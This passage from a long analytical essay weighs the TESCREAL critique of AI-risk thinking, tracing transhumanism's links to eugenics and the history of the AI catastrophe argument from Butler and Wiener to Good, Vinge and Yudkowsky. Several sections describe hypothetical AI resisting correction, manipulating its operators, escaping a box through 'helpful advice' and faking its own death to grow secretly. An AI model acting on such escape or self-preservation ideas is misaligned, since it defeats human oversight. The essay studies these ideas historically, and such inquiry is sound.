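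Torres may well have good reason to be upset, but this doesn't answer the point about the missing strands. Lazar didn't name any in the published remarks. One candidate is the worry about controlling machines that scientists expressed in the mid-twentieth century. If they expressed it before any transhumanists had organised, Lazar's objection seriously weakens the claim that concern about AI comes from the bundle, but has much less effect on the claim that the bundle motivates the race to AGI. Torres told Sirius that the ideology motivates that race rather than AI in general, and a history of the race can leave out most of the people who built chess programs and speech recognisers.

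### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

The Truthdig article gives two definitions that cover very different groups of people. The strict one requires endorsing most or all of the bundle, while the loose one requires only a link to more than one part of it.

Torres lists MacAskill as an example under the loose definition, and rightly, since he co-founded effective altruism and is a leading longtermist. The strict definition is harder to apply, even to someone this prominent. Torres also calls him an advocate of transhumanism, which brings his total to three of the seven ideologies, one short of the majority that the strict definition requires. If accepting transhumanism also means accepting the three ideologies that Torres treats as its variations, his total rises to six and he meets the definition.

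Yoshua Bengio is a more important test, because he is a Turing Award winner who made his name in neural networks and not in any of the seven movements. In May 2023 Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. She gave as her grounds, in the tweet reproduced by People of Color in Tech (2023), that he was writing about "rogue AI" and prominently citing people like Bostrom. Neither of those is one of the seven ideologies. On this evidence Bengio fails the strict definition, and he meets the loose one only if citing Bostrom counts as a link. (It would have to be approving citation, since Torres cites Bostrom constantly.)

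The table also includes a requirement that Torres added later, the belief that we ought to create posthumans. Altman probably meets it, since he has suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants."

| Person | Endorses most or all | Linked to more than one | Wants posthumans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacAskill | Three of seven, or six if the variations count | Yes | Unclear |
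| Altman | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Bengio | No evidence | Only if citing Bostrom is a link | No evidence |

If writing about rogue AI makes someone a TESCREAList, as Gebru's use of the label in a tweet suggests, then TESCREALists are behind the fear of rogue AI by definition, and no evidence about Bengio's reading or career could show otherwise. But a tweet is not a considered definition, and in the academic paper, which Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews."

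Torres has added an eighth group, effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its supporters set out to counter and even mock effective altruism, and they want AI development to be fast and unregulated. E/acc has no letter in the acronym, but Torres includes it because both groups ultimately want to colonise space. Torres also told Sirius that TESCREALism is what the far-right writer Richard Hanania calls the "tech right." That label fits Andreessen far better than it fits someone who wants governments to ban AGI.

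Other writers have dropped the distinctions. Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, presents TESCREAL to Catholic readers as a single movement that amounts to a new religion. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, groups former employees who warn of catastrophe with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that their talk of a rogue AI conceals reactionary aims. But people who leave a company and then warn the public about its products seem unlikely to be working with it.

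The TESCREAL label is so broad that it predicts very little about what anyone will do. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence; his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky denounced the attack, and Andreessen blamed it on an "apocalypse cult." Torres considers Altman, Yudkowsky and Andreessen all TESCREALists. To understand why they were on different sides, one has to know how likely each thinks disaster is.

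### A real network without a single creed

One can accept what Gebru and Torres say about the network and reject what they say about the ideology. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) come close to this view in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They wanted to calm a quarrel between researchers who study harms such as discrimination and those who study loss of control. The quarrel was so heated that they withheld some of their references and thanked nobody by name.

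Bristow and colleagues trace the problems of AI safety to mid-twentieth-century control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. They add that the people now working on AI safety come largely from one community, united by the wish to prevent existential catastrophes. They cite research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared ways of deciding what to believe. If both claims are true, the TESCREAL movements supplied many of the people who hold the concern today but did not start it. However, Bristow and colleagues give the older history only half a sentence, so it needs support from other sources.

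Their most useful contribution is a distinction borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls. A concept is a general idea that people can share, and a conception is one detailed interpretation of it. Nearly everybody accepts the concept of justice, for example, but people disagree about what justice requires. Similarly, people can agree that AI should not cause a disaster without agreeing that AGI is humanity's destiny. Bristow and colleagues think the ideas Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in history and whether we should want it.

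Torres, for example, keeps the concept but rejects the conception. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", which is very close to P4. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres spent a decade in the movement, so their fear may still descend from it. But they kept that fear after they stopped believing in the utopia, so it cannot be only the reverse of their earlier hope.

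Gebru and Torres could reply that the conception has shaped the concept. Nobody needs a theory of how to control a superintelligence unless they already think AI research is heading towards one. This reply is reasonable, and it means someone has to check the research agenda piece by piece to see which parts depend on the ideologies. Bristow and colleagues also say this work is needed, but leave it to others.

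Critics also describe how the concern could spread without any ideology. Talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It can also encourage regulations that burden smaller competitors, and it lets companies avoid awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Media companies benefit too, because stories about doom attract readers. A chief executive might repeat the extinction argument for commercial reasons, and an academic with no interest in posthumans might help the company by repeating it sincerely. We can't tell from these commercial benefits who thought of the argument, but they make its popularity in Silicon Valley weaker evidence of a shared ideology.

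### Where the three positions part

Much of the dispute depends on how many people who fear AI also want a posthuman future. Torres told Sirius that many tech leaders wouldn't even use the word "transhumanism", but strongly suspected that such ideas were "the water that these people swim in." Brennan thinks many effective altruists fear AI but don't want that future. Neither has figures. A survey could help by asking AI safety researchers about P1 to P4, and then separately about uploading minds, settling space and replacing humanity. If nine in ten of those who accepted the risk also wanted posthumans, Brennan's objection would look weak. If only three in ten did, Torres would have described a minority of the field.

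Torres and Brennan disagree about what counts as extinction. Torres insists that transhumanists like Yudkowsky are in favour of extinction because posthumans would take our place, so the doomers are trying to prevent one kind of extinction in order to bring about another. Brennan, who calls Yudkowsky one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have ever met, thinks the doomers are simply trying to keep everyone alive. In Brennan's view, an upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan, so moving everybody into computers need not kill anyone. No survey could settle this disagreement, because it depends on what makes someone the same person, which philosophers have debated for centuries and still do.

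The historical disagreement is about what would have happened without these movements. Torres credits longtermists with pioneering the field of AI safety. Lazar's objection suggests that other people might have developed the worry anyway, and Bristow and colleagues' history makes that more plausible, though perhaps the field would have been smaller and started later. Nobody can test this directly, but old books and papers can show which premises of the core risk argument, if any, were missing until an Extropian supplied them.

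## Does the line run back to eugenics?

The argument for tracing transhumanism to eugenics depends heavily on Julian Huxley. He became a fellow of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and was its vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. In 1957 he published an essay called "Transhumanism." In Truthdig, Torres calls him the most notable of the leading eugenicists among the early transhumanists. Nobody disputes these facts, but More and Morrow launched *Extropy* thirteen years after Huxley died, and they could have got their ideas from other people.

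### When Huxley named transhumanism

In a social media thread, Torres dated the idea of transhumanism to Huxley's 1927 book *Religion Without Revelation*. Several scholars have wrongly given the same date for the word. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) draws on Huxley's private papers, which include a note of 11 February 1951 sketching a new religion for the future under that name. Huxley credited the word to T. S. Eliot, whose recent play had a character talk about people being "transhumanised" through suffering. Huxley first used it in public that April, in a pair of lectures in Washington.

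The mistake probably arose because Huxley published a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* in 1957, the same year as the essay. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, report that the word appears in the revised edition, and they credit Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak with correcting the date in 2015. They also note that Bostrom had repeated the wrong date in his history of the movement, so transhumanism's critics weren't the only ones to make the error.

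Torres is closer to the truth about the idea. In the 1927 edition, Huxley wrote that people were beginning to see they could control human nature as well as the rest of nature: "That has hardly as yet got a foothold; but it is coming." According to Dunér, Huxley had worked out much of his transhumanism long before he had a name for it. He thought natural selection had gone about as far as it could and that humans should now direct evolution themselves. Huxley's *Transhumanism* opens with the thought that in a few of us "the universe is becoming conscious of itself."

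Others had used the word before Huxley. The French engineer Jean Coutrot was planning a handbook of transhumanism in 1939, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall discussed the transhumanism of St Paul in 1940. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous and may have passed the word on, though Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle the point. Coutrot also corresponded with the surgeon and eugenicist Alexis Carrel, and once sent him his warmest "transhumanist" regards.

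Some transhumanists deny that Huxley's version had much to do with biology. Natasha Vita-More, who wrote a transhumanist manifesto in 1983, says he only wanted people to create a better environment for themselves. Huxley's other writings make this hard to believe. He recommended that couples use sperm from selected donors, and throughout his life he wanted to discourage people he considered "genetically defective" from having children. Dunér concludes that he was thinking of biological change on a scale that might produce a new species. She adds that his later eugenics was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion.

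### What the Extropians took from him

More says he took nothing from Huxley. He says he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990, and that Huxley's use of it came to light only "years after the term was independently coined." Back issues of *Extropy* make that chronology look doubtful. In 1991 the magazine printed a list of futuristic words that credited "transhuman" to Julian Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. So somebody at the magazine had heard of Huxley within about a year of More's founding essay, though that doesn't show that More had read him before writing it. A similar list in 1993 dropped Huxley's name and added a reference to genetics to the definition of "transhuman." Dunér suggests that Huxley's name beside that definition might have been an uncomfortable reminder of eugenics, or that the editors didn't know he had thought about such things.

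There is better evidence that the word reached More through other people. In 1989 he favourably reviewed *Are You a Transhuman?*, by the futurist FM-2030 (formerly Fereidoun Esfandiary). FM-2030 taught at the New School in New York, and his surviving reading lists include D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg* (1965), which recommends Huxley's "transhuman" as a name for a superior kind of person. FM-2030 could recall only that he must have hit on the word while teaching.

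More also recommended a book by Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Ettinger wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 and later couldn't remember where he had found the term. A third book on More's list, about living longer, mentions Huxley's "trans-humans". It seems likely that More got the word from Huxley at second or third hand, whether or not he realised it.

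But the people who passed on Huxley's term were not much interested in breeding. The psychologist Abraham Maslow recommended it to a colleague in 1967, and the journal they had founded together reprinted Huxley's essay the next year. Maslow wanted people to fulfil their potential, and his readers were the Californians who went to Esalen and took up Eastern philosophy. FM-2030 saw biology as a tyrant. "How free am I if I cannot choose my own body", he wrote in 1973. Ettinger knew about eugenics, but he expected engineers to improve people who were already alive, so he thought its believers had badly underestimated the speed of change.

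*Aux origines contemporaines du transhumanisme* (2015) contrasts Huxley's sense of responsibility for future evolution with FM-2030's libertarian wish to try out every possibility, and concludes that the two can't really be combined. Dunér sees more continuity. She finds in both thinkers the idea that the human species is unfinished, that evolution is speeding up, and that humans are about to take charge of it. The two readings are compatible if FM-2030 kept Huxley's story about evolution but dropped his plans for the population.

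### Skinner's conditions applied

Huxley's doctrine came before More's and resembles it. Dunér calls some of the similarities uncanny. Huxley described the evolution of mind as "anti-entropic", and More built a philosophy on extropy. Huxley wanted people to strive for "more life", and More, who was born Max O'Connor, changed his surname partly to reflect the same desire. Both read Nietzsche enthusiastically. They differ most over the individual. Huxley thought about the species and showed little interest in living forever himself, while More considers the death of each person the greatest evil.

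The claim of influence fails Skinner's requirement that the later thinker could not have got the idea elsewhere. Max More could also draw on Ettinger, FM-2030, the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary and a good deal of science fiction. His essay for Humanity+, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, traces the movement to Enlightenment humanism. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the Marquis de Condorcet wondering whether humans might improve without limit and some day die only by accident or from very gradual wear. Condorcet died in 1794, nearly thirty years before Galton was born.

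Dunér replies that Enlightenment writers wanted to rearrange society on rational lines, but before Darwin they could not see human beings as a half-finished product of evolution. That seems right, and it rules out Condorcet as the only source. But it makes Darwin indispensable, not necessarily Galton, since many people who accepted evolution never became eugenicists.

Historians disagree about how much this history matters. Alison Bashford thinks the only real difference between Huxley's project and today's transhumanism is the place of the individual. Elise Bohan, who wrote a history of the movement, calls the supposed link an "error", but she relies on what More and Vita-More say about it, the same kind of testimony that scholars declined to accept from Bernstein. Dunér thinks Huxley helped shape transhumanism, but that the wider trends would most likely have been the same if he had never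 coined the word. If she is right, Huxley himself fails the test of descent, because people would probably have become transhumanists without him.

Removing the whole eugenics movement from history is a different case. In his 1923 essay *Daedalus*, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and that babies would grow in artificial wombs. Bostrom credits the essay with setting off a chain of discussions about the future. Haldane was still arguing for eugenics in the 1960s, along with Huxley and the geneticist Hermann Muller. Bostrom condemns state eugenics and notes that about 64,000 Americans were forcibly sterilised under it. But he doesn't connect the programmes with Haldane, and he introduces Huxley as the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund without mentioning the Eugenics Society.

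Without the eugenicists, More's generation would have inherited far less speculation about redesigning the human species. Eugenics is therefore probably one ancestor of transhumanism, alongside the Enlightenment, Darwinism and science fiction. It is much harder to say whether transhumanism would have arisen without eugenics.

A few documents could change this verdict. A notebook or letter by More from before 1990 that cited Huxley, Haldane or Muller on improving the species would be strong evidence of direct influence. A marked-up copy of Halacy's book among FM-2030's papers would do the same for the word. In *History of transhumanism*, an archived message to the Extropians' email list, More says he would like to publish a 1995 conference talk that traced the roots of their thinking back to ancient times. If such talks and the messages around them never mention a eugenicist, the link will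 look weaker.

### Eugenics by choice

Torres's second argument, which doesn't depend on who read whom, is that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, known as "liberal eugenics." The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended the practice in a 2004 book of that title. On this view, the state should have no ideal of the perfect citizen, but parents should be free to use genetic technology to give their children better prospects. Jürgen Habermas used the same phrase to warn against the practice.

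Philosophers who accept the label do so because the aim looks much the same. Galton wanted the next generation to be healthier and more intelligent, and a couple choosing an embryo for those traits wants the same for their child. The methods and the person making the decision have changed. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer proposed that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived from a chosen donor, because the child would embody their ideals. In 2003 Bostrom similarly speculated that some parents might find an enhanced child easier to love.

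Defenders answer that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. Without the sterilisation laws and the murders that the Nazis committed in its name, they argue, it would be medicine that people ask for. Max More rejected central control, and his magazine advertised a recorded lecture on how humanity could change its nature without it. The historian Diane Paul has observed that both sides in this debate like to describe the old eugenics by its most brutal measures. Supporters of enhancement do this to show how different they are, while opponents do it to show where enhancement leads.

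The absence of coercion makes an enormous moral difference, but it doesn't separate transhumanism from eugenics historically, because many eugenicists also hoped to get their way by persuasion. Huxley dismissed the idea of "eugenic policemen" as a travesty in 1926.

Heredity offers a better case for a break between eugenics and transhumanism. All eugenicists wanted to change which people would be born. Many of the things transhumanists want most, such as freezing the dead, slowing ageing and uploading minds, would change existing people without altering their children's genes. Unlike these, choosing embryos for intelligence is liberal eugenics by any definition. Agar, who defends liberal eugenics, has warned against the radical enhancements that transhumanists favour, so a person can support liberal eugenics without being a transhumanist.

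Calling transhumanism eugenics also makes the genealogy partly true by definition. If second-wave eugenics includes any attempt to improve people by technology, then transhumanists are eugenicists regardless of what they had read, and the label is no evidence of where they got the idea.

### Eugenic attitudes among people who fear AI

Transhumanists did not get their interest in intelligent machines from Huxley. Dunér identifies this as one of the clear breaks between him and his successors, who took from cybernetics the possibility of a future that was not organic at all. In 1962 the novelist Arthur C. Clarke wrote that with the computer humanity had invented its own successor, which Huxley never imagined. Connecting eugenics with the fear of AI therefore requires evidence that eugenic ideas shaped what later writers thought about machines.

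Torres's best-known evidence is the racist email Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996. In his apology of January 2023, Bostrom said that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but he left the question of genetic differences between races to others. Readers can reasonably find that inadequate. The email is good evidence of what one very influential writer was willing to say in his twenties, and of what he thought the list would tolerate, but it contains nothing about the danger of machines.

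A passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is more relevant, because the paper is a founding document of the field. Under "dysgenic" pressures, he suggested that civilisation might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that such people seemed in some places to be having fewer children. He wrote that, given enough time, this could make humanity less intelligent and more fertile, and he named the resulting species *homo philoprogenitus*, a lover of many children. This is an old eugenic worry, almost unchanged, and Torres is right to call it one.

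Torres doesn't quote the part that follows, where Bostrom said that IQ scores had in fact been rising dramatically for a century and that human evolution was far too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. Bostrom's case for worrying about badly programmed superintelligence is in a different part of the paper and doesn't rely on the dysgenic passage about fertility.

Some remedies are more closely connected with eugenics. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points. Yudkowsky has suggested making people smarter so that they can work out how to control AI. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that evolution gave us a morality suited to small groups, which leaves us unfit to handle nuclear weapons or environmental disaster, and that we may therefore need biomedical help to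 become better people. Dunér finds that argument virtually identical to Huxley's. These proposals are fair evidence for the view that eugenic habits of thought have survived among people worried about catastrophe. But people look for remedies to a danger only after they believe in it, so the proposals don't show that the worry itself came from eugenics.

### Where "general intelligence" comes from

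Critics can reply that eugenics entered the subject through its vocabulary. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2023 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, reports a long series of tests on an early version of GPT-4. The paper's first version took its definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, with 52 signatories including herself. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas and learn from experience.

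Gottfredson wrote the statement during the row over *The Bell Curve*, and other parts of it report different average IQs for Black and white Americans. The Pioneer Fund, which American eugenicists founded in 1937, had paid for some of her research. The statement was a strange source for a paper about a chatbot, since the definition is bland and there were dozens of others. The definition doesn't mention race or heredity, and the tests of GPT-4 don't depend on the rest of the statement. The paper is also about how close the model came to AGI, so it is better evidence about the people building AGI than about those who fear it.

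The connection goes back well before Gottfredson. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a single underlying factor, which he called general intelligence, or *g*, and measured it with statistical methods that Galton had pioneered. In 1912 he and Bernard Hart looked forward to a day when people might need a minimum score to vote or have children. So the phrase "general intelligence" does come from psychologists with eugenic ambitions.

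But the phrase took on a different meaning in computer science. Spearman's *g* is a pattern in the differences between people. If everyone were equally good at everything, there would be no *g*, however clever they were. IQ also compares people with one another. Testers set the average for each age at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average and higher than about 98 per cent of people's scores. If everyone's ability doubled, testers would still set the average at 100 when they next revised the test.

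IQ scores rank people against others their age, which doesn't work for a machine, so AI researchers needed a different measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, including Gottfredson's, and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their mathematical version adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Psychologists clearly influenced this work, as its list of sources shows, but the resulting measure doesn't compare people with one another.

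### Do the premises need IQ?

P1 is the claim that people can build machines more capable than themselves. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, imagined in 1965 a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Good's phrase assumes that some people are cleverer than others, but it compares the machine with all of them. P1 doesn't depend on why people vary or whether they pass the variation on to their children. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible minds, whereas eugenicists think the differences between people decide the fate of nations.

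The idea that intelligence is a single quantity matters to one version of the argument. Good went on to suggest that such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion." This is easiest to believe if intelligence is one thing that a machine can have more and more of. If it is a collection of separate skills, a program might become superb at writing code without getting any better at persuading people or running a laboratory, and the explosion might stop. Critics of psychometrics have a serious objection here, but it is an objection to *g* and would be just as strong if Spearman had opposed eugenics all his life. The objection also does not refute P1, because a machine could surpass us in one skill after another.

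P2, that the machine's goals may differ from ours, fits badly with eugenics. Eugenicists tended to treat intelligence as a mark of worth and hoped that cleverer people would make a better society. People who accept P2 think that a highly intelligent machine might pursue worthless or terrible goals. Someone who trusted intelligence to bring good values with it would not be very worried about superintelligence.

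According to P3, such a machine would gain by resisting correction and acquiring power. This reasoning concerns means and ends, and it applies to a stupid machine as well as a clever one, since cleverness only affects whether the attempt succeeds. It doesn't rely on the old racial hierarchy in which superior minds naturally rule over inferior ones, though the suspicion that it does is understandable given what some of these writers have said about race. P4 requires no view about who is worth more, because extinction would kill people regardless of their intelligence.

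So none of the four premises needs IQ, heredity or a ranking of human beings. Eugenic ideas could still have led somebody to one of them. The most likely place to find evidence is the Extropian list. A message from the 1990s in which Bostrom or Yudkowsky reasoned from differences between races, or from a decline in human intelligence, to the danger of machines would show this. If their early messages about that danger cite Good and other computer scientists instead, such a message probably doesn't exist.

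## Did transhumanists originate the fear of AI catastrophe?

Transhumanists did not invent the fear of AI catastrophe. By 1970, eighteen years before More and Morrow launched *Extropy*, the British statistician I. J. Good had put each of the four premises of the core risk argument into print in some form. But Good also proposed an association to study the danger, and for decades nobody started one. Yudkowsky, who had spent his teens on the Extropians' email list, eventually founded an institute for the purpose.

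### Butler, Čapek and Turing

P1, that people can build machines more capable than themselves, is the oldest premise. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer and later a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius", four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler thought machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He wrote this twenty years before Galton coined the word "eugenics", though both men drew on Darwin's work.

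Butler thought the successors would probably treat us as well as we treat horses and dogs, since they would have no evil passions and would need people to feed and mend them. He accepted half of P4, the permanent loss of human control, but neither P2 nor P3. He still recommended war to the death against every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also imagined people longing for "a fertile union between two steam engines."

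Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) ends in extinction, the other half of P4, with robots killing every human being but one. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the paper on large language models with Gebru, points out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Čapek's robots were artificial biological creatures. They are also workers in revolt, so the play is more about labour than about a computer pursuing a badly chosen goal.

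Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed the subject in two talks in 1951. In one he warned that a thinking machine might think better than we do. He said we might control it by turning off the power at strategic moments, but we would still feel humbled, and the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote." In the other talk he expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars disagree about how serious he was, and some read the talks as satire on intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Turing stated P1 and the loss of control in P4, but he didn't say what goals the machines would have or why they would resist us.

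### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

The first clear statement of P2, that a machine's goals may differ from ours, came from Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener rejected the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His evidence was a draughts program that learned from its own games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener thought designers would lose track of how such machines reached their decisions. Because the machines worked so fast, designers might understand a mistake only when it was too late to correct.

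Wiener's examples are about machines that do exactly what they were told. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that has learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points even though its own country is destroyed. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, "the purpose put into the machine" had better be what we truly want and not something that only resembles it.

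Wiener accepted P1 only in part, since he expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. That hardly weakens his warning, which requires only that the machine be faster than its makers. P3 is almost entirely missing, because he thought people would fail to correct the machines by being too slow, not because the machines would resist. He came closest to P3 when he wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." On P4, he thought the machine domination that Butler had foreseen was coming nearer.

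By 1960 Wiener was an outsider to the new field of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy had coined the name for a grant proposal to fund a 1956 summer workshop, whose proposed topics included "self-improvement" by machines. According to Bender, McCarthy and his co-authors wanted a label that would appeal to their funders and distance them from Wiener's cybernetics. This split came before Wiener's 1960 warning and may help to explain why few AI researchers took it up.

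### Good's three papers

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two talked about intelligent machines over chess. James Barrat describes their friendship in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI. Drawing on a 1996 interview with Good, Barrat traces Good's best-known paper to his interest in artificial neural networks, and says IBM asked Good in 1960 to assess the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. Good's interest probably began a little earlier, since he titled a 1959 paper "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata."

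In that paper Good described what he later called an intelligence explosion. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. Good thought the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He added that what mattered was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings." The passage covers P1, P2 and P4.

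Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is the one people usually quote, but Barrat notes that they tend to leave out two parts of it. One is the opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The other is the condition in his claim that such a machine would be the last invention we ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

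Good added a version of P3 in 1970. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, and he explained why that might not work. The machine could recommend well-paid older men as its operators, because they wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good wrote that we should therefore keep an eye on the motives of machines, as we do with politicians.

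This is an excellent story about one machine resisting correction, but P3 is the claim that resisting would help a machine achieve *most* goals, including dull ones. Good didn't explain why a machine with a modest goal would resist.

| Writer | P1: more capable machines | P2: different goals | P3: resisting correction | P4: extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | No | No | Loss of control |
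| Čapek, 1920 | Partly | Only as a revolt | No | Extinction |
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | No | No | Loss of control |
| Wiener, 1960 | Partly | Yes | Barely | Loss of control |
| Good, 1959–70 | Yes | Yes | One example | Extinction |

Other people had similar ideas before 1988. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program learns to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Marvin Minsky, one of McCarthy's co-authors on the workshop proposal, wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* in 1984. Minsky warned that if programs could make themselves more powerful, the slightest careless mistake in their design might lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

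The Extropians and their circle therefore did not originate the whole core risk argument. They could still have originated the general form of P3, which nobody on this list had stated.

### From Moravec and Vinge to the Extropian list

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988, the year *Extropy* first appeared. He wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that we should build them anyway. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or the dying sun would destroy us sooner or later, and that only a large and highly capable culture could survive such things.

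Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was much gloomier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 talk at a NASA conference, he took the word "singularity" from John von Neumann, another pioneer of computing, though he thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, quoting Good's paragraph, including the condition about docility. Vinge said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. John Burden and colleagues note in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), that Vinge named the "physical extinction of the human race" as one of those consequences.

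Vinge also argued that locking up a superintelligence would fail. He asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge's argument goes further than Good's story about the operators, because the machine needs only speed and somebody to talk to.

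The Extropians' email list opened in 1991, and its members discussed Vinge's ideas at length. Muehlhauser writes that hundreds of discussions on the list produced important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. This strongly supports Torres, since it comes from the head of the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

A discussion in 1998 shows how the list worked. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been on it from the start, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's talk. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky and More, the founder of Extropianism, and the argument then moved to the list. Yudkowsky thought More had underestimated how different from people an AI would probably be. He began drafting a reply, which by 2000 had grown into "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first long work on how to build a friendly superintelligence. More therefore influenced Yudkowsky's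 work on AI safety, but through Yudkowsky's disagreement with him.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky learned about transhumanism before he learned about the Singularity. At eleven he read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about cryonics, nanotechnology and similar projects. Later, in a collection of Vinge's stories, he read Vinge's description of trying and failing to imagine a future with minds greater than ours. Yudkowsky remembered thinking, "Yep. He's right", and knowing at once that he would spend his life on it.

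Neither book made him afraid. When he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, aged about seventeen, he wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. In essays from 2008 he recalled assuming, contrary to P2, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build such a machine. By the time of his first major work there, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he thought that the first AI able to improve itself might have almost absolute physical power over the world, so its designers would have to make it friendly, but he still thought they could. By his own account, he had admitted to himself by about 2003 that the AI he once hoped to build might have killed everyone. Burden and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly when the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its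 dangers, and that Yudkowsky considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

The order of events partly supports Torres. Yudkowsky hoped for superintelligence before he feared it, and if he had never wanted to build one, he would have had less reason to wonder what its goals might be. But he became afraid because he gave up a belief he had held as a transhumanist, that great intelligence brings goodness with it. Bostrom later named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and someone can accept it without having any opinion about posthumans.

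### What Bostrom added in 2002

Bostrom joined the Extropian list in 1995. His paper "Existential Risks" appeared in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Torres objects to the second half of this definition. Badly programmed superintelligence was one of many risks Bostrom listed, along with nuclear war and engineered viruses.

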